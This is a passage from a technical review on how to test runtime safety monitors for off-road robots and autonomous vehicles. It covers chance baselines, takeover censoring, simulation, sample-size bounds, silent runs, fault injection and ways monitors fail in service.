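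Errors also differ in how much harm they cause. Salvi and colleagues first scored several road-vehicle monitors on every object the camera software missed, and two of the trained monitors did no better than random alarms. The researchers then counted only missed cars that could lead to a collision. Their own monitor disrupted driving far less than the others, but its safety gain was zero. They argue that little gain was available because they had already excluded the conditions in which the camera software was unreliable.

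A monitor can even score well by raising an alarm after a fixed time. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a published failure detector for robot arms with a clock that used no sensors and raised an alarm after a set number of steps. In four of five tasks, the clock matched or beat the detector on balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of failures and successes classified correctly. On one task, the clock scored 0.971 and the detector 0.712. Successful runs had ended early while failed ones continued to the time limit, so a late enough alarm separated them almost perfectly. On that task, the detector did no better than chance at telling failures from successes among runs still in progress at the same moment.

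Off-road drives have no fixed end that a timed alarm could exploit, but a random alarm can still catch some events if the window between the onset of danger and the takeover is long. If the window lasts 10 seconds, a monitor that fires at random ten times an hour will catch about 3 percent of events, or 4 of the 142 in Kang and Seo's test of CUSP, their off-road alarm. CUSP caught 85, so chance explains very little of its result. The weakest of the nine methods they compared it with caught 3. Running a random alarm and a timed alarm through the same test takes little effort and would show whether a monitor's score is any better than theirs.

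### What would have happened without the takeover

When a person takes over from the vehicle, testers cannot observe what it would have done next, a problem statisticians call censoring. A detection rate based on takeovers therefore measures how often the monitor agreed with a person, not how often it would have prevented harm.

A monitor's detection rate for takeovers can differ greatly from its detection rate for real failures. Suppose that 28 of the 142 takeovers in the CUSP test prevented a real failure, about the same share as in Google's early road simulations. CUSP detected 85 of the takeovers and missed 57, so it could have detected all 28 or missed them all. Its detection rate for real failures could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

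Simulation is the safest way to estimate what would have happened without a takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes a "what if" method for this. If the simulated car would overlap another road user, a second model predicts how that person would have responded. Waymo calls the method "informative, but not definitive". Over more than 6.1 million miles, Waymo recorded 18 actual contacts, and the simulations added 29 more. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers resulted in no contact when simulated, but that figure includes routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety.

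*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades each simulated outcome by the smallest time to collision, from a crash down to a minor conflict, which captures near misses that a count of collisions would leave out. An off-road team could similarly grade its tests by the smallest remaining margin before rollover.

A simulator can also show when an alarm would have come too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robot arms at regular steps, then restored each state several times and tried different responses. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50 percent. In one set of 66 failures, 14 included a recoverable state when the arm could only carry on, and 34 included one when it could also use a scripted recovery move.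 By that test, no alarm, however early, could have rescued the other 32 with those two responses.

Before trusting such results, the researchers checked that a simulation restored from a saved state and run without random disturbances repeated the original run. An off-road simulator should similarly reproduce real drives. It may reproduce a collision with a tree, where shape and speed decide the outcome, but fail to reproduce driving on soft soil.

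For soil, a team can get better evidence from a small, cheap robot that it can afford to lose. The team lets the robot continue past the point where a person would have taken over, at low speed and with a winch ready. If about half of 50 such trials ended in failure, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate would be roughly 36 to 64 percent. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than none. The results may not apply to a heavy vehicle, which gets stuck in different places.

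Independent review of the logs takes the least effort but provides the weakest evidence, because reviewers can't see what would have happened without the takeover. It works well for removing takeovers that weren't prompted by a hazard. *DRARL* (2025), which uses takeovers to improve road-driving software, includes casual takeovers in its tests to check whether the method recognises that nothing in the traffic caused them. Reviewers should work separately and without seeing the monitor's alarms, since an alarm could persuade them that a harmless slope was dangerous.

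A team could use all three methods on the same takeovers. Reviewers would remove the irrelevant ones, simulation would settle those that depend on shape and speed, and the team would test a sample of the rest with the expendable vehicle.

### How many events are enough

A monitor with a true miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of missing nothing in *n* independent events. For 300 events, the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent is

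*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994

If a monitor misses none of 300 test events, its miss rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For *n* events with no misses, the upper bound is about 3 / *n*, so a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 events. If the monitor misses one event, the 1 percent bound takes about 473 events in total.

The events must be independent, and in the field they often aren't. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that the safety operator tended to intervene often and briefly, in only some parts of the missions. If a team collects its 300 events by driving past 30 banks ten times each, and the monitor always reacts the same way to the same bank, the monitor has passed only 30 independent tests. The bound is then nearly 10 percent.

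CUSP detected 85 of 142 events, or 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 52 to 68 percent. That interval again assumes independent events, but the detection rates at the five sites ranged from 31 to 80 percent. Treating each site as a single observation gives an average of 51 percent and an interval of about 27 to 75 percent, which is the better guide for a team that wants to use the alarm somewhere new. At Site I, which had a real planned path and less obvious hazards, CUSP detected 4 of 11 events, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15 to 65 percent.

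False alarms need hours of safe driving. Kang and Seo set each threshold from a two-minute warm-up with a budget of ten false alarms an hour, so they should expect only a third of one false alarm in that time:

10 × 2 / 60 = 0.33

A two-minute warm-up without alarms gives little evidence about whether the threshold is set correctly. If false alarms arrive at random, a monitor that averages 30 an hour has a 37 percent chance of staying silent for two minutes, and one that averages 90 an hour has a 5 percent chance. A team would need 18 minutes without an alarm to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below ten an hour. Measuring a rate of ten an hour to within about 20 percent takes about 100 false alarms, or ten hours.

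The full test gave better evidence than the warm-ups. The rates and driving times at the five sites imply about 32 false alarms in 3.4 hours, or 9.4 an hour, with an interval of 6.4 to 13.2. CUSP therefore came close to its false-alarm budget overall, but two minutes of driving could not have guaranteed this result at any one site.

### Running silently and injecting faults

In a silent run, the monitor receives live data and records its alarms, but nobody sees them and the vehicle doesn't act on them. The alarms are hidden because a supervisor who heard one might take over in response, and that takeover would then be recorded as proof that the alarm was right. CUSP ran this way on the two sites where the robot drove itself.

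A silent run also shows delays that can be missed in a replay. Li and colleagues point out that a result computed from an image becomes available when the processing finishes, not when the image arrives. The vision model in Shah and colleagues' system takes about 0.7 seconds to process images from three cameras. If a team recorded an alarm from such a model at the time the images arrived, it would overstate the lead time by about 0.7 seconds. A robot moving at 4 metres per second travels about 2.8 metres in that time.

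*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends separating the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed parts of each drive in the log. The log should also include what triggered the takeover, what the software proposed, what the vehicle did and how it ended. Without these records, a skilled supervisor can make a poor planner look safe. A drive that finishes autonomously after a takeover still counts as assisted.

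Silent runs rarely include enough broken sensors, so the next step is to break some on purpose. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conditions outside the system's permitted use, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs that look ordinary but on which the model fails. A test with only fog and blurred images would leave out the last kind, which for an off-road robot might include a firm-looking crust over mud.

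The team should also freeze the camera image, shift the position estimate, delay messages and cut the radio link. Another test, which is easy to forget, is to crash the monitor itself while the vehicle is moving. If the vehicle carries on as normal, the monitor needs a separate timer that starts the fallback when the monitor's regular signal stops.

### Letting the monitor act

A team can measure how much harm a monitor prevents only by letting it intervene. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes simulations that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the dangerous behaviour it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. In the field, the team can drive the same routes with and without the monitor in random order, starting at low speed with a supervisor ready to stop the vehicle.

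*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a study of software agents, gives a simple test for the result. Let *r* be the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervention then helps only if the original failure rate exceeds

*p*\* = *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In an invented example, a monitor rescues 60 percent of failing drives and spoils 5 percent of good ones. It increases the number of completed drives only if more than 0.05 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 7.7 percent, of drives would fail without it. On easy ground with a failure rate of 2 percent, it would reduce the number of completed drives. This calculation gives spoiled and failed drives equal weight, so a team that could lose the vehicle should instead weight each outcome by how serious it is.

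Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found a similarly tight limit on false alarms for robot arms. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the start would do worse than never intervening if it also stopped more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. The real monitors did better on conventional detection and timing scores in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms never gave a better result than not intervening in the 15 comparisons that tested this. All of those failures were timeouts, which waste time but cause no damage. A monitor on a vehicle near a cliff can raise many more false alarms and still be useful, because a failure there could destroy the vehicle.

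The agent study suggests a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. A pilot that size can reveal whether a monitor spoils many drives that would have gone well, but it is too small to detect a modest safety benefit. A team would need about 435 drives with the monitor and 435 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10 to 5 percent. For rarer losses, most of the evidence has to come from simulation and staged hazards.

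### What a proof of the logic covers

A formal proof can cover every situation that the monitor's logic might face, whereas tests can cover only some. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a language in which the same definitions can be run as a program and used in computer-checked proofs. It compares distance, speed and contact force with set limits and assigns one of four risk levels. It then has the robot continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.

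The proofs show that the monitor always chooses an action its policy permits, never continues unless it has rated the situation as safe, and never picks a harsher action than the policy requires. These results hold for every possible set of readings and limits, which Rashid's seven example scenarios alone could not have shown.

The theorems cover every possible set of inputs, including wrong ones. If a dirty sensor reports that a person is 3 metres away when they are actually 30 centimetres away, the monitor can correctly rate the reading as safe and let the robot continue. The theorems also hold if someone enters the warning and stopping distances the wrong way round. Rashid's proof does not cover how sensor data is collected, and he leaves whoever installs the system to choose the limits. He has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot.

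Likewise, a proof could guarantee that a rover stops whenever measured slip exceeds 40 percent, but not that visual odometry measures slip correctly or that 40 percent is low enough. A proof would have caught the error in Naik and colleagues' braking formula only if the engineers had also written down the correct physics for comparison. Formal verification is well worth doing for the small program that decides when to act, because a mistake there would undermine every other test, but it can't replace those tests.

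### How monitors fail in service

A monitor that passes every test can still become unreliable later, and some of the ways are hard to see from its alarm count.

| Failure | How it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor shares sensors with the planner | Both miss the same hazards | Cover or disconnect one sensor at a time |
| Calibration drifts | Scores on familiar safe ground slowly rise or fall | Repeat a reference route and replay a fixed set of logs |
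| The team widens limits after each stop | Limits move in only one direction, and stops fall but takeovers don't | Require evidence and an expiry date for each change |
| Alarms come after the last safe moment | The detection rate is high, but losses continue | Measure lead time to the last safe moment, not to the takeover |
| Repeated stops annoy the operators | Overrides come within seconds, or the monitor is often off | Log every override and every hour without the monitor |

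Shared sensors are the easiest of these to overlook, because the monitor and planner may use different software. In the long off-road drive with eight interventions, two small trees stood outside the camera's view and in lidar blind spots created by the sensors' mounting pillars. A monitor using the same camera and lidar would have missed them too.

A blind spot shared by the planner and the monitor can make a vehicle much less safe. Suppose the planner misses 1 percent of hazards and the monitor misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 percent of hazards. But if half the planner's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss those hazards, which are 0.5 percent of the total, and another 0.05 percent elsewhere. Together they now miss 0.55 percent, more than five times as many, although the planner is no worse and the monitor still catches 90 percent of hazards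 outside the blind spot. A bumper switch, a wheel-current limit or a second camera at a different height would help more than a better algorithm.

Widened limits are harder to judge, since some of the Mars teams' changes were sound. One warning sign is a limit that has changed several times without any new measurement of what the vehicle can survive. Before the next drive, the team should replay earlier hazards with the new limit and count how many the monitor would now miss.

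Operators may have good reason to disable a monitor, but, as the designers of Auto GCAS recognised, it cannot prevent accidents while it is off. The loss of protection can be greater than the share of hours without the monitor suggests, because frequent stops would lead an operator to switch it off on rough ground, where hazards are more likely. The test report should therefore count as a miss any hazard the vehicle meets while the monitor is off.
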